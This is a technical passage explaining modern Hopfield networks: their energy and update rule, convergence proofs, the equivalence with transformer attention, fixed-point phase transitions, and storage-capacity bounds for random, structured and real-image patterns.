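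At $\beta = 1$, the new energy ranks binary states exactly as the exponential one does, because the quadratic term is the constant $d/2$ on those states and the logarithm preserves order.

Completing the square gives the energy a geometric meaning. Since $\xi^\mu \cdot s = \frac{1}{2}\|\xi^\mu\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\|s - \xi^\mu\|^2$, the quadratic term cancels and

$$E(s) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{\mu=1}^{N} e^{\beta\|\xi^\mu\|^2/2}\; e^{-\beta\|s-\xi^\mu\|^2/2} + C .$$

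Each pattern contributes a bell-shaped bump of width $1/\sqrt{\beta}$, taller for patterns with larger norm, and the energy is low where the sum of the bumps is high. This sum is a Gaussian mixture, and *Identifying Stochastic Dynamics from Non-Sequential Data (DyNoSeD)* (2025) treats the network as a special case of one. The minima of the energy are the peaks of the mixture. Patterns much closer together than $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ share a single peak, so the network can't retrieve them separately.

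### Deriving the update

Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the stored patterns, and let $p = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\mathsf T} s)$ be the softmax weights of their overlaps with the state. The energy is the sum of a convex part, $\frac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 + C$, and a concave part, the negative of the log term. The log term is convex because its matrix of second derivatives is $\beta$ times the covariance of the patterns when pattern $\mu$ has probability $p_\mu$, and the variance along any direction is never negative. The concave-convex procedure, which Ramsauer and colleagues take from Yuille and Rangarajan, is a standard two-step method for energies of this form.

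The first step replaces the concave part with its tangent at the current state $s_t$. The gradient of the log term there is $Xp_t$, the average of the patterns weighted by $p_t$, so the result is

$$U(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 - s \cdot Xp_t + \text{const}.$$

A concave function never rises above its tangent, so $U(s) \geq E(s)$ everywhere, with equality at $s_t$.

The second step minimizes $U$. Its gradient is $s - Xp_t$, which is zero at

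$$s_{t+1} = Xp_t = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\mathsf T} s_t) .$$

This is the update rule, which Ramsauer and colleagues write as $X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{\mathsf T}\xi)$, using $\xi$ for the state. The new state is always a weighted average of the stored patterns, so its length never exceeds $M$.

The energy cannot rise, because

$$E(s_{t+1}) \leq U(s_{t+1}) \leq U(s_t) = E(s_t) .$$

The first inequality holds because $U$ lies above the energy, and the second because $s_{t+1}$ minimizes $U$. Since $U$ is a parabola with its lowest point at $s_{t+1}$, we can also tell how much the energy falls:

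$$E(s_t) - E(s_{t+1}) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_{t+1} - s_t\|^2 .$$

The energy falls even though all $d$ components change together, which the classical network does not guarantee. Dehghani writes the gradient of the energy as $s - Xp$, which shows that the update is also a gradient descent step of size 1. A step that long could overshoot the minimum in general, but it can't in this network because the concave part of the energy only reduces the upward curvature of $\frac{1}{2}\|s\|^2$.

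### Whether the state settles

Ramsauer and colleagues' Theorem 1 guarantees "global convergence", meaning that from any starting state, the energies $E(s_t)$ approach the energy of some fixed point. That energy need not be the lowest overall, and the state itself could still drift among points of equal energy.

Theorem 2 shows that the steps $\|s_{t+1} - s_t\|$ shrink to zero, that every point the state keeps returning to is a fixed point, and that these points all have the same energy. Either the state converges, or these points form a connected set. If there are only finitely many fixed points at that energy, the state must converge. Shrinking steps alone would not guarantee this, because steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to an infinite distance, so a state taking them could circle a ring-shaped valley forever.

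The theorems also allow the limit to be a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. The research group's blog, ml-jku, says the updates converge to a local minimum, but later notes that this includes saddle points and that none appeared in the experiments.

Theorem 2's condition about finitely many fixed points is hard to check. When all patterns have the same length, the update is identical to mean shift, a statistical algorithm that places a bump on each data point and climbs to a peak of their sum. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of Mean Shift*, report that it is still unknown whether a sum of Gaussian bumps in two or more dimensions always has finitely many critical points. They also describe several early convergence proofs for mean shift that were not rigorous.

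A later proof that they discuss, and extend to other kinds of bump, avoids the question. It uses the Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat an analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near every point) can be close to a critical point. Applied to the Hopfield energy near a limit with energy $E^*$, it gives $\|\nabla E(s)\| \geq c\,(E(s) - E^*)^\theta$ for some $c > 0$ and $\theta < 1$. Write $e_t = E(s_t) - E^*$. The length of each step equals the length of the gradient, so the bound on the energy drop leads to

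$$e_t^{\,1-\theta} - e_{t+1}^{\,1-\theta} \;\geq\; (1-\theta)\,\frac{e_t - e_{t+1}}{e_t^{\,\theta}} \;\geq\; \frac{(1-\theta)\,c}{2}\,\|s_{t+1}-s_t\| .$$

When we sum these inequalities over all later steps, the left side telescopes to a finite number. The state therefore travels a finite total distance and converges. This argument does not require patterns of equal length, so the state of the softmax network always converges, which is a stronger result than Theorem 2. The limit may still be a saddle point.

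### The equivalence, line by line

The proof that the update is attention needs only a change of names and one multiplication. Take the keys $k_1, \dots, k_N$ as the stored patterns and the query $q$ as the starting state. One update gives

$$q' = \sum_{\mu=1}^{N} p_\mu k_\mu .$$

The weights $p_\mu$, the softmax of the scores $\beta\, k_\mu \cdot q$, are the attention weights. The update differs from attention only in averaging keys instead of values.

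To handle many queries at once, write the queries as the rows of a matrix $Q$ and the keys as the rows of $K$, so that $K = X^{\mathsf T}$. With the softmax acting on each row, the update becomes

$$Q' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\, QK^{\mathsf T})\,K .$$

Next, set $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$ (transformer papers write $d_k$ for $d$) and multiply both sides on the right by a matrix $W_V$:

$$Q'W_V = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) K W_V = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V, \qquad V = KW_V .$$

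The right-hand side is the attention formula. Matrix multiplication is linear, so applying the matrix to each key before averaging gives the same result as applying it to the average.

The last line brings in the tokens. Let the rows of $Y$ be the vectors of the tokens that supply the keys, and the rows of $R$ those of the tokens that supply the queries. Then $K = YW_K$ and $Q = RW_Q$, and the output is

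$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{RW_Q W_K^{\mathsf T} Y^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) Y\, W_K W_V .$$

Ramsauer and colleagues then make two substitutions to reach the self-attention of a transformer:

- They set $R = Y$, so that queries and keys come from the same tokens. This is a special case of the formula, and the proof covers it.
- They replace the product $W_K W_V$ with a single free matrix, also called $W_V$. This changes the formula. In the proof, a value is a linear function of its key, so two tokens with the same key must also have the same value. In a transformer the value comes directly from the token, and the two values can differ.

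The paper makes both substitutions in one sentence. The blog's version of the proof stops at $V = KW_V$, omits the second substitution, and calls the result transformer attention. The attention weights are the same either way, so the equivalence is exact for the weights and for the average of the keys. It extends to a head's output only if the values depend linearly on the keys.

### One update with numbers

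For the three keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the query $(0.8, 0.2)$, the overlaps are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.8. At $\beta = 1$, their exponentials are 2.23, 1.22 and 0.45. Dividing each by their sum, 3.90, gives the weights. The new state's first coordinate is the first weight minus the third, and its second coordinate is the second weight.

| $\beta$ | Weights on the three keys | New state | Energy before | Energy after |
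|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571, 0.314, 0.115 | (0.46, 0.31) | 0.579 | 0.476 |
| 8 | 0.992, 0.008, 0.000003 | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.176 | 0.137 |

At $\beta = 8$, the first update almost recalls the first key, and further updates converge to about $(0.9997, 0.0003)$. At $\beta = 1$, further updates move the state away from the first key and converge to $(0, 0.44)$, as they do from every other query. Attention stops after one update, so at $\beta = 1$ its output is neither a stored key nor a fixed point.

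Ramsauer and colleagues' Theorem 4 describes when one update is enough. If the query's largest overlap with a key exceeds its second largest by $g$, each of the other keys has a weight of at most $e^{-\beta g}$, so the new state lies within $2M(N-1)e^{-\beta g}$ of the best-matching key. In the example, $g$ is 0.6. The bound is 0.03 at $\beta = 8$, where the actual distance is 0.01. At $\beta = 1$ the bound is 2.2, more than the distance between any two keys, so it guarantees nothing. For a query close to a stored pattern, the gap is nearly the pattern's separation $\Delta$, which is its overlap with itself minus its largest overlap with any other pattern. The error after one update is therefore exponentially small in $\beta\Delta$, as the theorem states. The capacity theorem addresses how many random patterns are far enough apart for this.

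### Three kinds of fixed point

Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish fixed points that average all the stored patterns, fixed points that average a group of similar patterns, which they call metastable states, and fixed points close to a single pattern. The same quantity determines the stability of all three. A small displacement of the state changes the next state by the displacement times the matrix

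$$J = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(\xi),$$

the covariance of the patterns under the current weights, multiplied by $\beta$. A fixed point is stable if the variance of the patterns is below $1/\beta$ in every direction. That can happen because all the patterns are close together, because the weights single out a close group, or because nearly all the weight is on one pattern and hardly any variance remains.

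For each case Ramsauer and colleagues prove a sufficient condition:

- **Global average.** If every pattern lies within $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ of the mean, each update brings any two states closer together, so there can be only one fixed point.
- **Metastable state.** If the patterns in a group lie within $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ of the group's mean, and that mean is well separated from all the other patterns, an update cannot carry a state out of a certain sphere around the mean. The network then ends near the mean even if it starts exactly on one of the group's patterns.
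- **Single pattern.** If $\Delta \geq \frac{2}{\beta N} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(2(N-1)N\beta M^2\big)$, there is a fixed point within $1/(\beta N M)$ of the pattern.

These conditions are conservative. For the three keys above, the first guarantees a single fixed point up to $\beta = 0.9$, and the third guarantees one fixed point per key from about $\beta = 4.7$. Solving the fixed-point equations directly puts the change at about $\beta = 2.37$. Two new stable states then appear near $(\pm 0.7, 0.3)$ and move towards $(\pm 1, 0)$ as $\beta$ grows, while the original fixed point moves up to $(0,1)$. The single fixed point at small $\beta$ is only approximately the average of the keys. At $\beta = 1$ it is $(0, 0.44)$, while the mean is $(0, 0.33)$. The mean is an exact fixed point if all patterns have the same overlap with it, for instance if they are centered on zero.

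Ramsauer and colleagues use "metastable" differently from physicists, for whom it describes a local minimum that is not the lowest one. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) applies the physicists' sense to stored patterns themselves. A metastable state in Ramsauer and colleagues' sense may be the lowest minimum of all, because the bumps of $l$ nearly identical patterns add up, which lowers the energy at their average by about $(\ln l)/\beta$ compared with an isolated pattern of the same length.

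### How the fixed points change with β

Koulischer, Goemaere and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Temperature-Dependent Phase Transition in Modern Hopfield Networks*, worked out the change for patterns that all have the same length $M$ and the same angle $\varphi$ between every pair. (At most $d+1$ patterns can be arranged this way.) The update then reduces to an equation for the weights alone,

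$$p' = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{eff}}\, p), \qquad \beta_{\text{eff}} = \beta M^2 (1 - \cos\varphi) .$$

The effect of $\beta$ therefore depends on the patterns. Doubling the length of every pattern has the same effect as quadrupling $\beta$. The network also needs a larger $\beta$ to separate similar patterns than distinct ones. In a transformer, $\beta$ is fixed at $1/\sqrt{d}$, but training can change the lengths of the keys and the angles between them.

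With two patterns, equal weights are stable up to $\beta_{\text{eff}} = 2$, where the fixed point splits into two, one for each pattern. With more patterns there are two thresholds. The single-pattern states appear at the first, which can be found by solving Koulischer and colleagues' equations. The global average becomes unstable at the second, $\beta_{\text{eff}} = N$, which follows from the covariance condition.

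| Number of patterns | Single-pattern states appear at $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ | Global average unstable from $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 100 |

Koulischer and colleagues describe the two events as simultaneous, which is correct only for two patterns. Between the thresholds, both kinds of fixed point are stable, and the starting state determines which one the network reaches. With 100 patterns and $\beta_{\text{eff}} = 20$, the network recalls a pattern from a query close to it, but a query about equally close to all the patterns ends at their average. Koulischer and colleagues also stored 25, 50 and 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, started the network from noisy copies, and counted the distinct minima it reached. As $\beta$ increased, the count changed in the same way as for the idealized patterns.

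Equally spaced patterns have no groups, so they produce no metastable states. Schimmenti and Ciarchi (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory for the Equilibria of Modern Hopfield Networks*, developed a theory for arbitrary patterns. They rewrite the search for a minimum of the energy as a search for the weights $p$ that maximize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p^{\mathsf T} G\, p + \tfrac{1}{\beta} H(p), \qquad G = X^{\mathsf T}X, \quad H(p) = -\sum_\mu p_\mu \ln p_\mu .$$

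The matrix $G$ holds the overlaps between the stored patterns. The first term is large when the weight is on patterns that overlap strongly with each other, and the entropy $H$ is largest when the weight is spread evenly. Increasing $\beta$ reduces the influence of the entropy, so the weights concentrate. For equal-length patterns, the overlaps and $\beta$ determine all the fixed points.

If equal weights are a fixed point, they become unstable when $\beta$ exceeds the reciprocal of the patterns' largest variance in any direction. For random Gaussian patterns with an average squared length of 1, Schimmenti and Ciarchi estimate this threshold as

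$$\beta_c \approx \frac{N}{\big(1 + \sqrt{N/d}\,\big)^2} .$$

In their simulations, such patterns went through a single transition, from one fixed point to many, without an intermediate stage.

Patterns that form groups can have two transitions. Schimmenti and Ciarchi studied patterns of length 1 with an overlap of 0.9 inside a group and 0.1 between groups. Suppose there are 80 of them. Within each level the patterns are equally spaced, so the thresholds for equally spaced patterns apply, first to the groups and then to the patterns in one group. They give these values of $\beta$:

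| | 8 groups of 10 | 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages appear | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Global average becomes unstable | 9.9 | 47 |
| Single-pattern states appear | 46 | 20 |
| Group averages become unstable | 100 | 20 |

As $\beta$ slowly rises, a network that starts at the global average of 8 groups of 10 patterns moves to a group average at $\beta = 9.9$ and then to a single pattern at $\beta = 100$. With 40 pairs, the pair averages are stable between $\beta = 7.5$ and $20$, but the global average remains stable until $\beta = 47$, so the network moves directly to a single pattern. It reaches a pair average only if it starts near one. Schimmenti and Ciarchi found this skipping of the group-average stage in simulations with small groups.

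If stored patterns differ in length, some can be impossible to recall however large $\beta$ is. Suppose the network stores $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$. A query at $(1,0)$ has an overlap of 1 with the first pattern and 2 with the second, so the first pattern has negative separation and a large $\beta$ sends the state to $(2,0)$. Schimmenti and Ciarchi remove this bias toward longer patterns by subtracting half of each pattern's squared length from its overlap, which makes the network compare distances instead. Standard attention lacks this correction, so a long key can outscore a shorter one that is closer to the query.

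## 2020 to 2026: how many patterns the softmax network can hold

In a continuous network, the state settles near a pattern but rarely exactly on it, so counting patterns requires a new definition of storage. Ramsauer and colleagues draw a sphere around each pattern. They call the pattern stored if its sphere contains a single fixed point, every starting state inside the sphere converges to that point, and no two spheres overlap. The definition sets no minimum radius, so a pattern can count as stored even if it attracts only states very close to it.

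### The proven bounds

Their Theorem 3 concerns random patterns of equal length $M = K\sqrt{d-1}$. For a chosen probability of failure $p$, let

$$b = \frac{2K^2\beta}{5}, \qquad h = \frac{2}{d-1}\Big(1 + \ln\big(2\beta K^2 p\,(d-1)\big)\Big), \qquad c = \frac{b}{W_0(b\,e^{h})},$$

where $W_0(x)$ is the Lambert function, the solution $w$ of $we^w = x$. With probability $1-p$, the network can store at least

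$$N \geq \sqrt{p}\; c^{\,(d-1)/4}$$

patterns, provided that $c \geq (2/\sqrt{p})^{4/(d-1)}$. Rearranging this condition shows that it only requires the bound itself to come to at least 2.

Ramsauer and colleagues give two example settings, both with $p = 0.001$, but do not calculate the number of patterns. The table gives the counts for these and for a setting typical of an attention head, with 64 dimensions, $\beta = 1/\sqrt{64} = 1/8$ and keys of length about $\sqrt{d}$. All the counts are calculated from the formula.

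| | $d=20$, $\beta=1$, $K=3$ | $d=75$, $\beta=1$, $K=1$ | $d=64$, $\beta=1/8$, $K=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $c$ | 3.15 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| Value required | 2.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Patterns guaranteed | 7 | 11 | none |

The guaranteed number of patterns grows exponentially with $d$, but it starts very low. With $\beta = 1$ and $K = 1$, it rises from 11 at $d = 75$ to about 80,000 at $d = 200$.

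The condition fails for the attention head. The formula gives 0.3 patterns, and no choice of $p$ raises this above 0.4. If $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$ and the keys have length $\sqrt{d}$, the theorem guarantees two patterns only once the dimension reaches about 1,100. The theorem gives a lower bound on how many patterns a network can store, and its proof doesn't cover cases where that bound falls below 2, so the result doesn't show that attention heads have a low capacity.

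Theorems 4 and 5 apply to any set of patterns, random or not. They depend on the separation $\Delta$ of the target pattern and on a distance $r$, the larger of the distances from the pattern to the query and from the pattern to its fixed point. By Theorem 4, one update multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most

$$2\beta N(N-1)M^2\, e^{-\beta(\Delta - 2Mr)} .$$

Theorem 5 bounds the retrieval error, the distance between the updated state and the pattern itself, by $2(N-1)M\,e^{-\beta(\Delta-2Mr)}$. In both bounds, each unit of distance between the query and the pattern reduces the effective separation by $2M$.

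These bounds are also conservative at attention's usual scale. For example, ten keys of length 8 at right angles to each other, with $\beta = 1/8$, give $\beta\Delta = 8$. For a query very close to a key, Theorem 4 guarantees that one update multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most 1/2. For a query at a distance of 1 from the key, the bound on that factor is 3.6, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the query gets closer, although direct calculation shows that the correct key still gets more than 99 per cent of the weight.

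### A direct estimate for attention

A simple calculation gives a more useful figure for an attention head. Suppose that the keys are random with length about $\sqrt{d}$, that $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$, and that the query equals one of the keys. The matching key then has a score of $\beta d = \sqrt{d}$. The scores of the other keys approximately follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so their exponentials average $e^{1/2}$. The weight on the matching key is therefore about

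$$\frac{e^{\sqrt{d}}}{e^{\sqrt{d}} + N e^{1/2}},$$

which falls to one half at $N = e^{\sqrt{d} - 1/2}$. For $d = 64$ this is about 1,800 keys.

One half is an arbitrary threshold. Requiring 90 per cent of the weight to stay on the matching key reduces the number of keys to about 200. Half the weight is also too little for recall as Ramsauer and colleagues define it, because the output lies about halfway between the matching key and an average of the others. A second update would start from this weaker query and lose the matching key altogether. The same averages can be used to find the largest number of keys at which a fixed point survives near the matching key, by requiring that an update leave the state unchanged.

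| Dimension $d$ | Matching key has half the weight after one update | Fixed point survives near the matching key |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,800 | 130 |
| 128 | 50,000 | 2,150 |
| 256 | 5.4 million | 150,000 |

The first column of counts is more relevant to attention, which makes only one update. The second is closer to the definition of storage used in the capacity theorems.

Both columns grow roughly as the exponential of $\sqrt{d}$, much more slowly than the exponential of $d$ usually quoted for these networks, because transformers reduce $\beta$ as $d$ grows while the usual result keeps it fixed. Longer key and query vectors can offset this reduction. If training doubled the length of both at $d = 64$, the matching score would rise from 8 to 32, and the half-weight estimate from 1,800 to tens of billions. For the exponent to grow in proportion to $d$, the lengths would have to grow as $d^{3/4}$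 instead of $\sqrt{d}$.

The estimate also assumes that the query matches the key exactly. If the two have the same length but a cosine of 0.75 between them, the estimate for $d = 64$ drops from 1,800 to 245, and at a cosine of 0.5 it drops to 33.

### Thresholds from the random energy model

Lucibello and Mézard turned this kind of estimate into a general theory for large $d$. They write the number of patterns as $N = e^{\alpha d}$ and look for the largest $\alpha$ at which recall works. Their method uses Bernard Derrida's 1980 random energy model, which describes a disordered material whose energy levels are independent random numbers. In the softmax network, the overlaps between the state and the non-target patterns take the place of the energy levels.

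The combined strength of those patterns is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{\beta d}\,\ln \sum_{\mu \geq 2} e^{\beta\, \xi^\mu \cdot s} .$$

On the same scale, a target pattern of length $\sqrt{d}$ has strength 1 when the state equals it. This strength and $\phi$ both appear in exponents multiplied by $d$, so in a large network the stronger one gets nearly all the weight. If $\phi < 1$, the energy near the target is a parabola and one update recovers the pattern, but if $\phi > 1$, the minimum disappears.

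For patterns with independent Gaussian components, $\phi = \alpha/\beta + \beta/2$ as long as $\beta$ is below $\sqrt{2\alpha}$. In that range, exponentially many weakly matching patterns make up the crosstalk. At larger $\beta$ a few of the closest patterns dominate it, and $\phi$ stays at $\sqrt{2\alpha}$. Setting $\phi = 1$ gives the threshold for a typical pattern:

$$\alpha_1 = \beta\Big(1 - \frac{\beta}{2}\Big) \ \text{ for } \beta < 1, \qquad \alpha_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for } \beta \geq 1 .$$

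Substituting $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$ gives $N = e^{\sqrt{d}-1/2}$, exactly the half-weight estimate. Lucibello and Mézard treat attention's scaling separately and obtain $e^{\sqrt{d}}$ for large $d$, where the $-1/2$ in the exponent is negligible. In this regime the threshold is the same for one typical pattern as for all patterns, and it is the same for every random pattern distribution they study.

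With $\beta$ held fixed, the distribution matters a great deal. These are the exponents at $\beta = 1$:

| | One typical pattern | All patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian patterns | 0.5 | at least 0.173 |
| Random patterns of equal length | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Ramsauer and colleagues' bound, equal length | | at least 0.074 |

The threshold for all Gaussian patterns, $(\ln 2)/4$, is low because the patterns differ in length and the shortest are the easiest to outscore. Lucibello and Mézard's calculation implies that the first patterns to fail have about 71 per cent of the typical length. They prove only that the threshold is at least $(\ln 2)/4$, but their simulations put the true value close to it. When all patterns have the same length, the two thresholds coincide.

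Theorem 3 guarantees far fewer patterns than the estimate in the last row. In the theorem's second example setting, with 75 dimensions, it guarantees 11 patterns, while Lucibello and Mézard's exponent corresponds to roughly $10^{20}$. The larger number has weaker support because parts of the derivation are not rigorous, the formula holds in the limit of large $d$, and simulations with exponentially many patterns are possible only in small networks. Lucibello and Mézard extrapolated those simulations to large $d$ and found reasonable agreement with the formula.

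For patterns of equal length, the exponent has no upper limit. It grows as $\frac{1}{2}\ln\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, because a sharper softmax can distinguish patterns that are closer together. However, storing more patterns makes the basins smaller. Lucibello and Mézard measure a basin by the largest angle between a pattern and a random starting state from which one update still recovers the pattern. At $\alpha = 0.1$, their formulas give no recall at $\beta = 0.1$, a basin of 53 degrees at $\beta = 0.2$, and 65 degrees from $\beta = 0.52$ upwards, where the typical angle to the nearest other pattern limits the basin. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the largest possible basin is 37 degrees. If the number of patterns grows only as a power of $d$, the basins approach 90 degrees.

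### The free-energy analyses of 2026

Sumedha and Singh (2026), in *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, used a different method to reach the same threshold, $\beta(1-\beta/2)$ levelling off at one half. For networks with binary neurons, they calculated the free energy, which combines a state's energy with the number of states that share its overlaps. They treat the overlaps with non-target patterns as Lucibello and Mézard do, so the agreement is more a consistency check than independent confirmation.

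It mainly adds a comparison with power-law energies. At the load where recall first becomes possible, a network with $n = 3$ has an overlap of 0.85 of the maximum, so 7.5 per cent of its neurons are wrong. With $n = 10$, 1 per cent are wrong. The softmax energy has no errors at its threshold. For $n > 2$, Sumedha and Singh also find that the state with no overlap remains a local minimum at every load, so a power-law network can fail from a poor cue even when it stores very few patterns.

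In *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Dense Associative Memory*, Petrova, Polyachenko and State (2026) added random disturbances to the network's state during recall. A temperature $T$, separate from the inverse temperature $\beta$ inside the softmax, sets the strength of these disturbances. Energy is low near a pattern, but far more states lie away from it, so random motion tends to carry the network away. Recall is stable if the pattern's lower energy outweighs this effect and the crosstalk. Their equations for a sharp softmax energy give a maximum exponent of 0.5 at $T = 0$, about 0.35 at $T = 0.1$ and 0.15 at $T = 0.5$.

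The value at zero temperature conflicts with Lucibello and Mézard's result. Petrova and colleagues also use patterns of equal length, for which the exponent should have no ceiling. The difference comes from approximating the overlaps by a bell curve all the way up to a perfect match. Very large overlaps are rarer on a sphere than under a bell curve, so the approximation overstates the crosstalk. Petrova and colleagues also credit Ramsauer and colleagues with proving the exponent of 0.5, but Theorem 3 does not contain that value.

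### Spherical codes

All these thresholds are for randomly placed patterns. A network could hold more if its patterns were deliberately spread out. For patterns of equal length $M$, a pattern's separation is $\Delta = M^2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle to the nearest other pattern. Maximizing the smallest separation therefore means placing points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. Information theorists call a set of points on a sphere a spherical code, and they call the code optimal if it achieves this maximum.

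Hu, Wu and Liu (2024), in *Provably Optimal Memory Capacity for Modern Hopfield Models*, used this connection to find an upper bound on capacity. If patterns must be separated by at least some minimum angle, a network can store no more patterns than the number of points that fit on the sphere with that separation. At a fixed angle below 90 degrees, this number can grow exponentially with the dimension. For 60 degrees, the maximum is 240 points in 8 dimensions and 196,560 in 24. Hu and colleagues conclude that the upper bound grows exponentially, like the known lower bounds, when $\beta$ is large.

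The restriction to large $\beta$ matters for attention. Ramsauer and colleagues' condition for a fixed point near a single pattern requires a separation that depends on $\beta$ and the number of patterns. With $d = 64$, keys of length 8 and $\beta = 1/8$, a calculation shows that at most 17 keys can meet this condition, even if they are placed as far apart as possible. With 18 keys, the required angle is larger than all pairs can have at once. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more keys may still have fixed points. But the proof can't use the exponential growth in the number of well-separated points here, because that growth occurs only for angles below 90 degrees and the condition requires larger ones.

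Stored patterns do not usually form an optimal code, so Hu and colleagues study networks that first transform the patterns to spread them apart. *Uniform Memory Retrieval with Larger Capacity for Modern Hopfield Models* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which learns the transformation and then computes overlaps between the transformed vectors. Wu and colleagues report far fewer metastable states. Their training increases the average separation between patterns, but capacity depends on the smallest separation. Hu and colleagues solved this problem with an algorithm that, as the temperature approaches zero, finds the transformation with the largest capacity.

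In the simplest case the transformation is a matrix, like the one that produces keys in a transformer. A trained key matrix could in principle also spread its keys apart, but transformers are trained to make good predictions, and their loss has no separate term for spreading keys apart.

### Exact retrieval with sparse weights

Softmax gives every key a positive weight, so its output is never exactly one of several distinct keys of equal length. Sparse alternatives can set weights to zero. The best-known, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from each score and discards whatever becomes negative:

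$$p_\mu = \max(0,\; \beta\, \xi^\mu \cdot s - \tau), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that the weights add up to 1.}$$

With sparsemax, if the highest score leads the second by at least 1, the best-matching pattern gets a weight of exactly 1 and all the others get 0. One update then returns the stored pattern exactly. A family of functions with a parameter $t$ connects softmax, at $t = 1$, to sparsemax, at $t = 2$. The required lead is $1/(t-1)$, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. Hu and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues, among others, with deriving conditions for exact retrieval in sparse networks.

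The effect on capacity is largest at attention's usual scale. With 64 dimensions and $\beta = 1/8$, a query equal to a key of length 8 has a score of 8. Sparsemax retrieves that key exactly unless another key scores above 7. If the other keys have independent Gaussian components with variance 1, such a score becomes likely only with hundreds of billions of keys. Softmax gives the matching key only half the weight at 1,800 keys, because the small weights on the others add up even though none of them scores close to the match. Without those small weights, the exponent in sparsemax's capacity is about $(\sqrt{d}-1)^2/2$, which again grows in proportion to $d$. Sparsemax handles far fewer keys when the query is less accurate. At a cosine of 0.5 between query and key, it can handle about 740, compared with 33 for softmax.

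Petrova and colleagues analyzed an energy with a similar cut-off, called log-sum-ReLU, in which patterns beyond a certain distance contribute practically nothing. With the cut-off at a cosine of 0.5, they calculated that there is no crosstalk below $\alpha = 0.125$, so crosstalk does not destroy recall at any temperature in that range. However, a query outside its pattern's cut-off is not pulled towards that pattern, and spurious minima can appear between patterns at some widths.

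### Patterns that are not random

Real keys share features, form groups and may occupy only some of the available directions. For softmax, the effects of several of these properties follow from the half-weight calculation with $d = 64$, $\beta = 1/8$ and keys of length 8.

A component shared by all keys adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't change the softmax output. But the shared component still takes up part of each key's length. If it accounts for half of the squared length, only the other half distinguishes the keys, and the estimate falls from 1,800 keys to 48.

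Groups of similar keys interfere more with retrieval. In a group of ten keys with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair, the matching key has a score of 8 and the other nine have 7.2. Even with no other keys present, the matching key gets only 20 per cent of the weight. No capacity estimate based on random keys would predict a failure with only ten keys.

If the keys are random but lie in a subspace with $m$ dimensions, unrelated keys have larger overlaps because they have fewer directions in which to differ. Averaging the exponential of the score over a sphere in that subspace gives these estimates:

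| Dimensions that the keys occupy | Matching key has half the weight |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1,800 |
| 16 | 480 |
| 8 | 135 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 2 | 7 |

A curved surface is harder to analyze. It may bend through all 64 dimensions, so distant points on it have small overlaps, while nearby points are as crowded as in a low-dimensional space. Lucibello and Mézard leave extending their theory to patterns generated from such a hidden surface for future work.

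For power-law energies, Sakurai, Shimokawa and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, calculated the effect of bias, where one of a neuron's two values is more common than the other. They shifted the values to average zero and measured capacity as the number of patterns at which a single neuron's error probability reaches $1/d$. A fixed bias lowers the capacity from the order of $d^{n-1}/\ln d$ to at most $d^{n/2}$ for even $n$ from 4 upwards, and $d^{(n+1)/2}$ for odd $n$ from 5 upwards. The order stays the same only for $n = 3$. At $n = 4$, for example, the capacity falls from $d^3/\ln d$ to $d^2$.

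This happens because bias gives the crosstalk a nonzero mean, which works against neurons with the more common value. The mean grows in proportion to the number of patterns, faster than the random part. In a large network, very little bias is enough. At $n = 4$, the change sets in when the shares of the two values differ by an amount of order $(\ln d)/d$. Sakurai and colleagues show that adding an energy term that depends on the network's overall activity cancels the mean and restores the original order. Their analysis uses a Gaussian approximation for the crosstalk and does not cover the softmax energy.

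Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, tested the softmax network on real images. They stored between 10 and 500 images, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each pixel, and made one update with $\beta = 1$. A retrieval succeeded if the mean squared error was below 0.1, and a network passed at a given number of images if more than 90 per cent of retrievals succeeded. The standard network failed even with 10 images on all three kinds tested: handwritten digits, small color photographs from CIFAR-10, and larger photographs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and the random-pattern threshold for that dimension has hundreds of digits.

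The bias towards longer patterns is probably the main cause. Pixel values are never negative, so a bright image can outscore a dark one even when the query is a noisy copy of the dark one. When Zhao and Tang normalized the scores on CIFAR-10, the same network passed with up to 870 images. Their own method, which transforms the images before comparing them, passed with 5,000.

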